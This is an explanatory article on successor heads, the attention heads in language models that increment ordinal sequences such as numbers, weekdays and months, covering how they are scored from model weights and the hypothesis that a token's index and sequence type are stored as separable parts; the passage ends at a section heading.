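# Successor heads and how language models step through ordered sequences

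## What a successor head is and the background needed to follow it

A successor head is a component of a language model that moves one step along an ordinal sequence, which is a list with a fixed order, such as the numbers or the months. Given one member of the sequence, it raises the model's score for the next member, called the successor. For example, it raises the score for "Tuesday" given "Monday", "February" given "January", and "2" given "1". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) named the component in *Successor Heads* and reported it in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained network.

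A language model could produce these answers by storing each pair separately, much as it stores the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Successor heads caught researchers' attention because a single head handles weekdays, months and numbers. The model may give "Tuesday", "February" and "2" a shared code for second place, which the head acts on. Or the head may be a lookup table of unrelated entries. Telling these possibilities apart takes some knowledge of how a transformer works and of the tools for looking inside one.

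### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of the early work on successor heads, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The word "three" is a different token with a space in front than without one. Lan and Barez (2023), in *Locating Cross-Task Sequence Continuation Circuits in Transformers*, noted that without the space GPT-2 splits "eleven" into two tokens and "seventeen" into three. Experiments on ordinal sequences therefore tend to use only members that fit in one token.

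The first step, the embedding, replaces each token with a vector, which in GPT-2 Small is a list of 768 numbers. The model then keeps one running vector for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can separate out one component's contribution and study it alone.

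Each layer has two stages. In the attention stage, several attention heads work in parallel. They are the only parts of the model that carry information from one position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) stage, a plain feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Layers and heads are usually numbered from zero, so L9H1 is head 1 of layer 9, and MLP0 is the MLP stage of the first layer.

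An attention head does two jobs, and the mathematics keeps them apart. For a position *i*, the head adds this to the residual stream:

output at *i* = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ · *W*ₒᵥ · *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is the vector that the head receives at position *j*, either the current position or an earlier one. The weights *A*ᵢⱼ, called the attention pattern, add up to one and determine how much the head attends to each position. The OV matrix *W*ₒᵥ (for "output" and "value") determines what the head writes from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable, meaning that for a given amount of attention, the effect on the output depends only on the vector at the attended position. In GPT-2 Small the OV matrix is 768 by 768, but it reduces each vector to 64 numbers before producing the output, so one head can transmit only a small part of the stream.

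After the last layer, the unembedding converts the vector at the current position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If one token's logit goes up while the others stay the same, that token becomes more likely.

### One token's path through the head

Suppose that "Monday" stands somewhere in the text and that a successor head gives it all of its attention. The embedding turns "Monday" into a vector. MLP0 transforms that vector, and the result is the token's MLP0 representation, written *m*(Monday) below. The head's OV matrix then maps it to a new vector, which the unembedding *W*ᵤ converts into logits:

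logits = *W*ᵤ · *W*ₒᵥ · *m*(Monday)

Given "Monday", a successor head produces a higher logit for "Tuesday" than for the other weekdays. The whole path from embedding to logits is the head's effective OV circuit. Researchers can compute it for any token from the model's weights, without a prompt. They use it to calculate the successor score, which determines whether a head counts as a successor head.

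The path keeps MLP0 but skips nearly everything else in the model, including the attention heads of layer 0. Two findings support keeping MLP0. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues (2023) disabled each MLP stage of GPT-2 Small in turn on prompts such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", and disabling MLP0 hurt the model's answers far more than disabling any other. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Emmanuel Ameisen and Joshua Batson saw a sharp change in the vectors for ordinal tokens between the embedding and the output of the first MLP. They also noted that the shortcut gives sensible results even for heads in late layers, though in a running model those heads would receive a vector that many other layers had added to.

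The path cannot show whether the head attends to "Monday" in the first place. On the weekday prompts, L9H1 in GPT-2 Small gave the day only about 21% of its attention on average, and most of the rest went to the marker at the start of the text. When Gould and colleagues forced all of the head's attention onto the day, the model's answers improved. So a head can have an OV matrix that increments well but make only modest use of it.

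### Features, probes and ablations

Much of the research on successor heads concerns what in the vector *m*(Monday) lets the same matrix find the next item for days, months and numbers. Researchers usually describe such vectors in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents as directions in its vector space. If "is a month" is a feature, then the vectors for "February" and "June" have large components in that direction, and the vector for "Tuesday" does not. Directions can be added and subtracted, so researchers can edit a vector and observe how the head's output changes.

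Researchers commonly find features in two ways. One is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from the model's vectors, such as whether a token is a month. The other is to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose a property beforehand, but they do have to inspect the directions afterward to see whether they mean anything. Both methods can show that a vector contains information without showing that the model uses it.

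Ablation tests whether a model uses a component by replacing the component's output during a run and measuring how the model's answer changes. The replacement can be zero or an average of the component's outputs over other inputs, and the choice of inputs affects what the experiment removes. Gould and colleagues tried two kinds of average on the weekday task. One used sentences like "If today is house, tomorrow is", which keep everything in the question except the day, and the other used sentences like "If dog is tree, her is", which keep almost none of the question. Under both averages, ablating L10H3, a head that copies the day, did the most harm. Replacing outputs with zero made L0H8 and L11H0 look about as important. An ablation result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the original output.

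### How researchers found the heads

The April 2023 post on weekdays, written by Rhys Gould, Elizabeth Ho, Will Harpur-Davies and Andy Zhou and supervised by Arthur Conmy, is the earliest account that led to the name "successor head". They tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, and only L9H1 ranked the correct next day above the other six on every prompt. No head was perfect on months, but only L9H1 got at least eleven of the twelve right. For numbers, they built a stripped-down version of the model that sent the number straight to L9H1, and it answered 83 of 100 prompts correctly on a task the full model did badly. They described the head as applying a "successor" algorithm and reduced that algorithm to a single matrix, but left open how the matrix worked. One guess was something like a rotation that carries each token to the next.

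A second account, *One is 1* by L, Nanda and colleagues (2023), came out of a hackathon in July 2023. They asked how a model continues a familiar sequence, a question from a public list of open problems in interpretability. They used activation patching, which runs the model on a corrupted prompt such as "1 2 3 3", restores one component's output from the intact prompt "1 2 3 4", and measures how far the right answer recovers. L9H1 ranked first among the heads for digits, number words, months and weekdays. It was a very close second for letters, although the alphabet shared few other heads with the rest. For number tokens, the head's output often favoured something one or more steps ahead, and they suggested that it might be a "next" head as well as a "copy" head. Head L19H1 in the larger GPT-2 Medium looked similar, but they did not pursue it.

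They also looked for a single "next" direction, a fixed vector that could be added to any member of a sequence to produce its successor, but did not find one. A failed search at a hackathon is weak evidence, but it was an early hint that succession might require more than adding one fixed vector.

Lan and Barez followed in November 2023 with a study of the circuits, or sets of connected components, that GPT-2 Small uses to continue sequences of digits, number words and months. To compare incrementing with copying, they passed each test token's MLP0 representation through a head's OV matrix and checked whether the token's successor was among the five highest logits. It was 87% of the time for L9H1, compared with an average of about 3% across all heads. For L9H1, the original token was among the top five 59% of the time. Lan and Barez called L9H1 a "next sequence head".

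When Lan and Barez gave the head "March", its top five outputs were "fifth", "seventh", "fourth", "sixth" and "third", none of which is a month. They concluded that L9H1 does not appear to output months when it receives months. Seven months earlier, the weekday post had reported that the same head worked for nearly all of the months. The two findings are compatible, because the post compared months only with one another, while Lan and Barez compared all the tokens in the vocabulary. Still, they give different impressions of how clean the head's behaviour is, so any formal test has to specify which tokens it compares.

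Gould and Conmy wrote *Successor Heads* with Euan Ong and George Ogden. The paper appeared in December 2023 and then at the ICLR conference in 2024. It gave the heads the name now used for them and extended the search from GPT-2 to two other model families, Pythia and Llama-2. Lan and colleagues describe the discovery as independent and concurrent, which fits the fact that the two papers came out within weeks of each other. However, the April post was the first to report the behaviour of L9H1.

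### Why the discovery drew interest

This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a trained network into steps a person can follow. In 2023 the field's clearest results came from very small models. Elhage and colleagues had studied transformers with no MLPs and at most two layers, when GPT-3 already had 96. They called the neglect of MLPs a major weakness of their work. It was unclear whether such findings would carry over to the models people actually use.

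The universality hypothesis holds that different neural networks learn similar features and mechanisms when they train on similar tasks. Much research planning depends on it, because if it is true, a mechanism that someone works out in a small model will also explain part of a large one. Otherwise, researchers have to analyze each new model from scratch, and effort spent on small models is mostly wasted. Gould and colleagues offered successor heads as evidence for the hypothesis, since they can be described in one sentence and appear in models whose sizes differ by a factor of almost four hundred.

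Before successor heads were found, researchers already knew of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Anthropic lists these with previous-token heads and copy suppression as mechanisms that a few heads carry out in many different models. An induction head can work without information about what the tokens mean, because the answer is already in the text. The prompt "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" does not contain the word "Tuesday", so the order of the days has to come from the model's weights. A successor head therefore gives researchers a way to study how a network stores a piece of general knowledge.

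Gould and colleagues claimed that successor heads in different models act on a common representation, built from features that numbers share when they leave the same remainder after division by ten. This is a stronger claim than that the models behave alike. Two models might both turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" while encoding the days quite differently, and that would be a fairly weak kind of universality, since both learned from text in which Tuesday follows Monday.

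## How a head is tested for incrementing

The test for a successor head calculates what the head would add to the model's output if it attended only to a single token. The calculation uses the model's weights and doesn't require a prompt.

### The OV circuit and its effective version

The calculation starts from the OV circuit, which Elhage and colleagues defined as a product of three matrices:

OV circuit = *W*ᵤ · *W*ₒᵥ · *W*ₑ

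The embedding matrix *W*ₑ has one column for each token. The product has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries in GPT-2 Small. The column for "Monday" lists what the head would add to every token's logit if it attended only to "Monday".

Gould and colleagues changed the last term to get the effective OV circuit:

effective OV circuit = *W*ᵤ · *W*ₒᵥ · MLP0(*W*ₑ)

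Here each token's embedding first passes through MLP0 with no other tokens present, so the head receives the MLP0 representation instead of the raw embedding.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) used the same formula in *Copy Suppression* to study L10H7, a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logits of tokens already in the text. They included MLP0 partly because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. A token's embedding therefore matches its own row of the unembedding very well, and a model that left the embedding unchanged would tend to predict the token it had just read. The model needs an early step that changes the vector while keeping the token's identity available to later layers.

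McDougall and colleagues tested whether later layers of GPT-2 Small still depend on the raw embedding by deleting it from the residual stream just after MLP0 had added its output. On 3,000 documents, the loss, a standard measure of prediction error, fell slightly from 3.047 to 3.044. The later layers evidently do not need the raw embedding, so feeding it to a head in layer 9 would be odd.

Whether other models need the same correction is less clear. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, applied this kind of test to six models and twenty relations between tokens, such as country to capital. They included MLP0 for five of the models but dropped it for Llama-3.1 70B, where results were better without it. They also dropped it for heads in layer 0, which run before MLP0. Including MLP0 is best seen as an approximation that usually helps.

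### The succession dataset and the pass rule

Gould and colleagues tested heads on eight families of tokens, which together make up the succession dataset.

| Family | Members | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1, 2, … 200 | 200 |
| Number words | one, two, … twenty | 20 |
| Position words | first, second, … tenth | 10 |
| Days | Monday, Tuesday, … Sunday | 7 |
| Day prefixes | Mon, Tue, … Sun | 7 |
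| Months | January, February, … December | 12 |
| Month prefixes | Jan, Feb, … Dec | 12 |
| Letters | A, B, … Z | 26 |

The dataset also includes variants of these tokens, such as the same word with and without a leading space. Days and months wrap around, so the successor of "Sunday" is "Monday" and the successor of "December" is "January". The other sequences end, so "Z" has no successor and a head gets no credit for going back to "A".

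To score a head on a token, Gould and colleagues take that token's column of the effective OV circuit and look only at the logits for members of the same family. The head passes if the successor has a higher logit than every other member, including the input token itself. The successor score is the share of tokens on which the head passes:

successor score = (tokens whose successor has the highest logit in the family) ÷ (tokens tested)

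A head that scores above one half counts as a successor head. This threshold is a convention, but it is far above what chance would produce. A head that ranked the members of each family at random would pass about once per family, whatever the family's size. If we count each member once and ignore the variant forms, that is about eight passes in 290, or just under 3%. A head that always copied its input would score zero.

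The score pools all the families, and numbers make up about two thirds of the members in the table. By that count, a head could qualify by incrementing every number, even if it failed on everything else. The variant forms may change the proportions, but a head that handles few families could still score well overall. Gould and colleagues also broke down their best heads' scores by family, which is better evidence that one head handles several kinds of sequence.

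### A worked example

The logits in this table are invented. Each row shows how much an imaginary head adds to the logit for each day of the week after attending to the day on the left.

| Input | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.1 | **6.2** | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | pass |
| Tuesday | 0.6 | 1.5 | **5.8** | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | pass |
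| Wednesday | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | **4.9** | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | pass |
| Thursday | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 | **4.1** | 1.6 | fail |
| Friday | −2.0 | −2.4 | −2.2 | −1.9 | −1.1 | **−0.3** | −0.8 | pass |
| Saturday | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | **5.0** | pass |
| Sunday | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | **3.4** | fail |

The bold entry is the highest in its row. In the first three rows it belongs to the next day, so the head passes. Given "Thursday", the entry for "Saturday" is 0.2 higher than the entry for "Friday", so the head fails despite the small margin. Given "Friday", the head lowers the logit of every day, but it lowers "Saturday" the least, so it still passes. It also passes on "Saturday". Given "Sunday", the highest entry should be "Monday" because the sequence wraps round, but it is "Sunday" itself, so the head fails. The head passes on five of the seven days, which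 gives it a score of 0.71 for this family.

Suppose the same head, given "Monday", also adds 8.0 to the logit of "second", which is more than it adds to "Tuesday". If nothing else in the model affected the logits, "second" would be more likely than "Tuesday" to be the next word. The first row would still count as a pass, because "second" is not a weekday.

### How few heads score highly

In Pythia-1.4B, the model that Gould and colleagues studied most closely, the head with the highest score is L12H0. Its score is about eight times that of the runner-up. Since no score can exceed one, the runner-up's is at most about an eighth, so moving the threshold a long way in either direction would not change which head counts as a successor head in this model. (Scores in other models vary, and a later section compares them.)

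A more lenient test finds many more heads. One of Elhelo and Geva's twenty relations is "year to following", with pairs such as 1728 and 1729. A head gets a pair right if the second year is among its ten highest logits out of the whole vocabulary, and it counts as implementing the relation if it gets at least 15% of the pairs right. By that standard, 47 heads in GPT-2 XL and 22 in Pythia 12B implement the relation. The best head scored 95% in GPT-2 XL and 100% in Pythia 12B.

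A head could pass this low threshold by accident, for example because neighbouring years have similar embeddings. To check, Elhelo and Geva ran the test on random matrices with the same average and spread as the real ones. Across all the relations, 5 random matrices passed in GPT-2 XL, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 real heads, and none passed in the other models. Most of the 47 heads therefore probably do have some tendency to promote the following year, although many may do so weakly or for only some years. The sparsity that Gould and colleagues found applies to heads that increment reliably across many families.

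### Scoring against the whole vocabulary

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2024), an expanded version of the Lan and Barez study, kept the earlier rule that a head succeeds if the successor is among the five highest logits in the whole vocabulary. This test is harder than the 2023 definition in that it ranks the successor against about 50,000 tokens, but easier in that the successor only has to be in the top five. Scores from one test cannot be converted into scores from the other.

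| Head | Input | Output counted as correct | Score | Average head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small L9H1 | numerals 1 to 97 | next numeral | 87.37% | 3.29% |
| GPT-2 Small L9H1 | number words | next number word | 90.63% | 2.97% |
| GPT-2 Small L9H1 | months | next position word | 31.25% | not given |
| Llama-2-7B L20H17 | sequence members | next member | 33.3% | 0.46% |

On numerals, L9H1 has a copy score of 59%, meaning that 59% of inputs appear among their own top five outputs. Its successor score is 87.37%. The two scores can add up to more than 100% because the top five can include both the input and its successor. Given "78", the head's top three outputs are "79", "80" and "81".

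Given "six", L9H1 promotes "seventh", "eighth" and "seven", in that order. It would therefore fail a test that required "seven" to rank first in the whole vocabulary, but pass one that compared "seven" only with other cardinal number words. The mismatch is greater with months. Given "February", L9H1 promotes "third", so it seems to find the right place in the sequence but produce the wrong kind of word. Lan and colleagues found no other head in GPT-2 Small that turns a month into the next ordinal.

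L20H17 in Llama-2-7B scored 33.3%, which is lower than L9H1's score but about seventy times the average for that model. Only twelve of the model's 1,024 heads promoted the next member at all. The Llama-2-7B tokenizer splits "10" into "1" and "0", so Lan and colleagues tested this model only on the numerals 1 to 9. With so few inputs, one more success or failure would change a percentage considerably. The threshold of one half belongs to the other test, so a score of 33.3% does not rule out L20H17 as a successor head.

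### Whether the head supplies the step

A head could score well without incrementing if MLP0 had already turned "Monday" into a vector that encodes "Tuesday" and the head only passed it on. To rule this out, Gould and colleagues tried to read the successor directly from the early layers with the Tuned Lens, which uses a trained map to estimate the model's final prediction from the residual stream at an intermediate layer.

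"Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads in the Wild" tests whether a model's early layers can find a token's successor. It puts each test token at the end of a prompt that makes the successor the natural continuation. One prompt begins "The Monday Tuesday Wednesday and The", followed by the first token of the sequence to be continued. The paper then applies the Tuned Lens to the output of MLP0 in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. For GPT-2 Small, it leaves the layer 0 attention heads running to give the early layers the best chance of finding the successor. The lens predicted the successor less than 1% of the time. It usually predicted words that often follow the test token in ordinary text, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday".

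This is good evidence that the head's input from the early layers does not already contain the answer. It is weaker evidence for Gould and colleagues' further conclusion that the head is critical for succession, because a later component might also be able to do the incrementing. Lan and colleagues attribute more of the incrementing in GPT-2 Small to MLP9 than to L9H1.

The control is also weak evidence of how hard the step is. When a head passes the test, its OV matrix, which is a linear map, has recovered the successor from the MLP0 representation. The Tuned Lens result shows that a general-purpose map, trained to predict whatever comes next, does not recover it. The 1% figure is hard to compare with a head's successor score, since errors such as "time" and "morning" lie outside the token families and would not count against a head.

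### What the score leaves out

A successor score depends only on the order of the logits. Multiplying a head's OV matrix by 0.001 would shrink every logit by the same factor without changing the score, although the head would then have almost no influence on the model. The formula also omits layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the unembedding, so even the raw logits differ from what the head adds in a real run. A high score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of the head's effect, such as an ablation.

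The formula also covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, which comes from applying the unembedding to the head's output. A head can also affect the logits indirectly, through later layers that process its output and may strengthen or cancel its contribution. The successor score does not measure this indirect effect, but Gould and colleagues concluded from ablations on ordinary text that the effect matters little for succession in L12H0.

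Even so, scores from the weights predict fairly well what heads do in a running model. Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about 1728", recorded each head's output at the year, and counted how often the following year was among the top ten logits. In Pythia 12B, the correlation between this count and the score from the weights was 0.90 when they forced each head to attend only to the year, and 0.78 when they let it attend as it normally would. In GPT-2 XL, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.74. The high correlations under forced attention suggest that the shortcut through MLP0 approximates the fuller vector a head receives in practice well. The correlations are lower under normal attention because the score does not account for where a head attends.

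They also tested whether the model needs these heads to answer correctly. Given examples of years followed by the next year, Pythia 12B continued the pattern with an accuracy of 0.92. When they zeroed the outputs of the 56 heads with the highest scores for this relation, accuracy fell to 0, whereas zeroing 56 random heads left it at 0.87. The scores therefore identify heads that the model needs as a group, but the experiment does not show how much each head contributes, because all 56 were removed together.

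Extending the weights-only method to attention would be harder. McDougall and colleagues tried this for L10H7 by keeping only the part of its input along the attended token's MLP0 representation. On the examples where the head was most useful, its attention to the key tokens typically dropped by 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The MLP0 representation had worked much better as a stand-in when they studied the head's output. Based on the weights, L10H7 should put the token it attends to among its ten most suppressed tokens 84.70% of the time, and on real text it did so 78.24% of the time.

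Some later studies have looked for successor heads by attention alone. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave three models sequences of days, months, numbers and position words, and selected the five heads in each model that most selectively attended from the last item to that same item. In OLMoE 1B-7B, removing those five heads lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, while removing a group of heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 57.6. In OLMo 1B, all five candidates were in layer 0. Removing them lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, but removing five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 on average, so much of the drop probably came from disrupting the model's early processing.

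Xu concluded that the heads behind succession differ from model to model. The experiment shows that an attention pattern is a poor guide to what a head contributes. But it did not test the heads that Gould and colleagues defined, because Xu did not select heads by what they write. The 2023 test in its usual form would not work on the layer 0 candidates, since they act before MLP0.

The wording in this literature can obscure whether a head actually increments. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models learn to count, uses "successor-like" for heads that attend from one character to the separator just before it. The study briefly notes that the label describes only the attention pattern and does not assume that the head increments anything.

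## How a token's place in its sequence is separated from the kind of sequence

A head that increments days, months and numbers with a single matrix would have an easier job if its input kept a token's index apart from its sequence type. Gould and colleagues hypothesized that a token's MLP0 representation does this in the simplest way, as a sum of two vectors:

*m*(*i*, *s*) = *a*(*i*) + *b*(*s*)

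Here *m*(*i*, *s*) is the MLP0 representation of the *i*-th member of sequence *s*. The index part *a*(*i*) is the same for the *i*-th member of every sequence, and the type part *b*(*s*) is the same for every member of sequence *s*. So "February" and "Tuesday" would share *a*(2), and "February" and "June" would share *b*(months).

If the hypothesis holds, subtracting "January" from "February" cancels the type part and leaves *a*(2) − *a*(1). Subtracting "Monday" from "Tuesday" should leave exactly the same vector, so the four tokens form a parallelogram. The steps within one sequence can still differ, because *a*(3) − *a*(2) need not equal *a*(2) − *a*(1). The hypothesis is therefore compatible with the failed hackathon search for a single "next" direction.

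### Training the two projections

To find the two parts, Gould and colleagues trained two linear maps, or projections. One, written *P* here, extracts the index part of a token's vector, and the other, *Q*, extracts the type part. They required the maps to sum to the identity, *P* + *Q* = *I*, so that the two parts always add up to the original vector.

The test of a good split is whether parts from different tokens can be recombined. The index of "February" plus the type of "Monday" should give the second day of the week:

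*P* · *m*(February) + *Q* · *m*(Monday) ≈ *m*(Tuesday)

In an invented example with two-coordinate vectors, the first coordinate is the index and the second is a code for the sequence type, with 5 for months and 8 for days. "February" is then (2, 5) and "Monday" is (1, 8). *P* keeps only the first coordinate and *Q* keeps only the second, so adding *P* applied to "February" and *Q* applied to "Monday" gives (2, 0) + (0, 8) = (2, 8), which is "Tuesday". In a real model both properties are spread over many coordinates, so the projections have to be learned.

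Let *x* be the vector that supplies the index, *y* the one that supplies the type, and *z* the target. A correct split meets three requirements: the recombined vector equals *z*, the index part is the same for *x* and *z*, and the type part is the same for *y* and *z*. One way to turn these requirements into a training loss is to add up three squared errors:

loss = ‖*Px* + *Qy* − *z*‖² + ‖*Px* − *Pz*‖² + ‖*Qy* − *Qz*‖²

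The last two terms are needed because the errors they measure can cancel in the first. Since *Pz* + *Qz* = *z*, the error inside the first term is the sum of the errors inside the other two. Without the extra terms, *P* could leave some of the sequence type in the index part and still match the target, as long as the error from *Q* offset it.

Gould and colleagues also needed a way to tell which token a recombined vector represents. The model's own unembedding is unsuitable because it scores candidates for the next token, whereas an MLP0 representation mostly describes the current one. They trained a separate decoder to identify a token from its MLP0 representation. It correctly identified 97.4% of 1,000 tokens held out from training, so it should rarely be the cause when a recombined vector decodes to the wrong token.

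### What the decoder recovers

After ten epochs (passes through the training data), Gould and colleagues tested the projections on 500 pairs of tokens held out of training. The decoder produced the right token for every pair. This is good evidence that the parts can be recombined, although a token in a held-out pair may have appeared in other pairs during training.

Roman numerals are a harder test because the projections weren't trained on them. Their index parts still decoded correctly, except for "I", "V" and "X". These exceptions are reasonable because the three tokens are also the 9th, 22nd and 24th letters of the alphabet, so each has two indexes, and the MLP0 representation is computed without any context that could settle which one is meant.

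Gould and colleagues also tried a few words that belong to no ordinal sequence. The index part of "triangle" gave 3, and the index part of "week" gave 7. If such cases are typical, the index part represents something closer to number in general than to a place in a list. But these few informal examples are weak evidence of how often the method would fail on words chosen in advance.

### What happens under the successor head

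The researchers built the decoder, and the model does not use it. The more important test is whether the successor head treats a recombined vector as it would treat the real token. Combining the index of "February" with the type of "Monday" should give a vector for "Tuesday". Given that vector, the head should favour "Wednesday".

Accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.90 on the held-out pairs, and to 0.125 on Roman numerals. Roman-numeral tokens appeared in the head's output even though the type part had come from another sequence. Gould and colleagues attribute this to leakage, meaning that the index projection also carries some information about the sequence type.

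Giving the toy vectors a third coordinate, which is 1 for Roman numerals and 0 for days and months, shows how the decoder can miss leakage. This coordinate is always 0 in training on days and months, so training doesn't determine whether *P* or *Q* keeps it. If *P* keeps it, the index of "II" plus the type of "Monday" is (2, 8, 1) instead of (2, 8, 0). "Tuesday" is still the closest token, so the decoder's answer is correct. But the successor head multiplies the vector by its own matrix, and if that matrix is very sensitive to the third coordinate, the small error can dominate the output.

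Training on more sequences would help only to a limited extent. The index part is free of type only if *P* cancels the difference between every pair of type parts. Even training on all eight families of the succession dataset would provide at most seven independent differences, and a ninth sequence can introduce another.

The drop to 0.90 is much less worrying than the drop to 0.125 on Roman numerals. A successor head also makes mistakes on unedited tokens, so some of the missing tenth may be unrelated to the split. The Roman numeral result means that a linear projection can isolate the index well enough to identify a token without matching the index information the head reads. So even if the index is linearly decodable, the head may not receive it as a clean, separate part.

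### A similar division in what heads write

Ameisen and Batson at Anthropic found a related division in the outputs of heads instead of their inputs. For every head in an 18-layer model, they computed the effective OV circuit between ordinal tokens, this time including Roman numerals. They then used independent component analysis to approximate every head as a combination of a small set of patterns, added in different proportions.

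One pattern increments the index but only partly preserves the sequence type, so "1" makes "2", "two" and "second" more likely. Another maps any English number word or numeral to a fairly even mix of small numbers, which preserves the category but discards the index. Ameisen and Batson considered the two patterns consistent with a representation made of an index and a sequence type.

The match is imperfect. The incrementing pattern carries over mostly between related sequences, such as numerals and number words or months and their abbreviations, so it still depends partly on the type of sequence. The model's second-best successor head makes similar errors, confusing numerals with number words, and days with months, more than it confuses numbers with dates. Ameisen and Batson presented this work as preliminary. It also concerns what heads write, which is only indirect evidence about how the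 model stores the tokens they read.

### Evidence from newer models

Later studies have mostly tested parts of the hypothesis. The easiest part to confirm is that ordinal tokens carry a readable index. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes based on sine waves on six models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They fitted each probe to all but one member of a sequence and tested it on the one left out. In every model, the probes correctly placed every weekday except "Monday" and every month except "January". Štefánik and colleagues attributed these two errors to the probe's failure to handle the first position. But they fitted a separate probe for each kind of sequence, so the result doesn't show whether the sequences share one index code or each have their own.

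In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) compared the codes directly and found that they had little in common. Singh trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B to predict rank among the digits, the months and a set of size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". The three probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines between -0.2 and 0.2 at every layer (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). They should have been similar if the index part were the same in every sequence.

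This counts against the simple additive formula, but less than it might seem. Each probe had about a dozen examples or fewer in a space of 1,536 dimensions, where many different directions predict the rank equally well. The probes also looked for rank along a straight line, so they would do poorly if the index were stored as mod-10 features, which repeat every ten places. Singh did not test whether the model uses any of these directions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) transplanted parts of Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors between prompts and found that the model does use a common number code for months, weekdays and plain addition.

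The additive formula predicts that the model represents the days as a shifted copy of the first seven months. A weaker possibility is that the days are a rotated copy, with the same distances between members but along different axes. A single fixed projection can recover a token's index from shifted copies, but not in general from rotated ones.

In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared how four models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, represent the numbers 1 to 9 in tasks such as counting, comparison and addition. They found that the vectors from different tasks were closer to rotated copies of one another. After they shifted, rotated and rescaled the vectors from one task to fit another, the average mismatch was about 0.010, compared with at least 0.077 when they shuffled the numbers. Yet in the mathematical version of Qwen2.5, the directions that mattered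 for one task usually accounted for less than 20% of the variation in another. The exception was naming the next number and naming the previous one, which overlapped by 36% to 42%. They also saw digits and number words in separate regions with a similar internal order. This fits a type part added to a shared index, but the evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances.

As with the successor head, a shared linear map for hierarchical concepts did better at reading information out than at steering the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares a single linear map for all subject domains with twelve maps, each fitted to one domain and one depth of the hierarchy. Using the single map lowered decoding accuracy only from 0.75 to 0.66, but it lowered the score for interventions on the model from 0.56 to 0.36.

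### What a sum leaves out

The additive formula has no place for anything peculiar to one token. "March" is also a verb, "May" is an auxiliary, and "second" is a unit of time. A fuller formula would add a third term, called an interaction:

*m*(*i*, *s*) = *a*(*i*) + *b*(*s*) + *c*(*i*, *s*)

Gould and colleagues required *P* and *Q* to sum to the identity, so any such term must go into the index part, the type part or both. Their method therefore cannot measure its size.

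Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured the equivalent term for ordinary words in six models. They split the vector for a word such as "walk" into a part for the word, a part for its grammatical class (noun or verb) and an interaction between the two. The word and class parts were almost perpendicular, but by the last layer the interaction made up between 10% and 24% of the total, excluding variation due to context. The interaction also contained information about class. After the researchers removed the noun-verb direction shared across words, a probe on Pythia-1.4B could still tell the two uses of a word apart with 94% accuracy, against 50% by chance. So subtracting a shared type direction does not necessarily remove all the information about type.

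The interaction was below 1% at the embedding layer, but this is weak evidence for a simple sum early in the model. "Walk" has the same embedding whether it is a noun or a verb, so there is almost nothing to split there, whereas "February" and "Tuesday" already have different embeddings. In a separate experiment on artificial languages, small networks with a nonlinear layer often developed a slight interaction even when the language was purely additive. MLP0 is also nonlinear, so its representations of ordinal tokens are unlikely to be an exact sum.

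Choosing the projection based on what attention heads read might separate a token's place from the kind of sequence more cleanly. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, did this for word meanings in Llama-2-7b, using the weights of heads that copy meanings. Vector sums such as "Athens" − "Greece" + "China" = "Beijing" came out right 80% of the time on the transformed vectors, compared with 47% on the raw ones. For ordinal sequences, one could similarly train the index projection on the successor head's output, keeping some sequences out of training. If it then worked on Roman numerals, that would suggest the leakage came from the 2023 projection rather than from a flaw in the hypothesis.

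## The features that repeat every ten and what happens when they are edited

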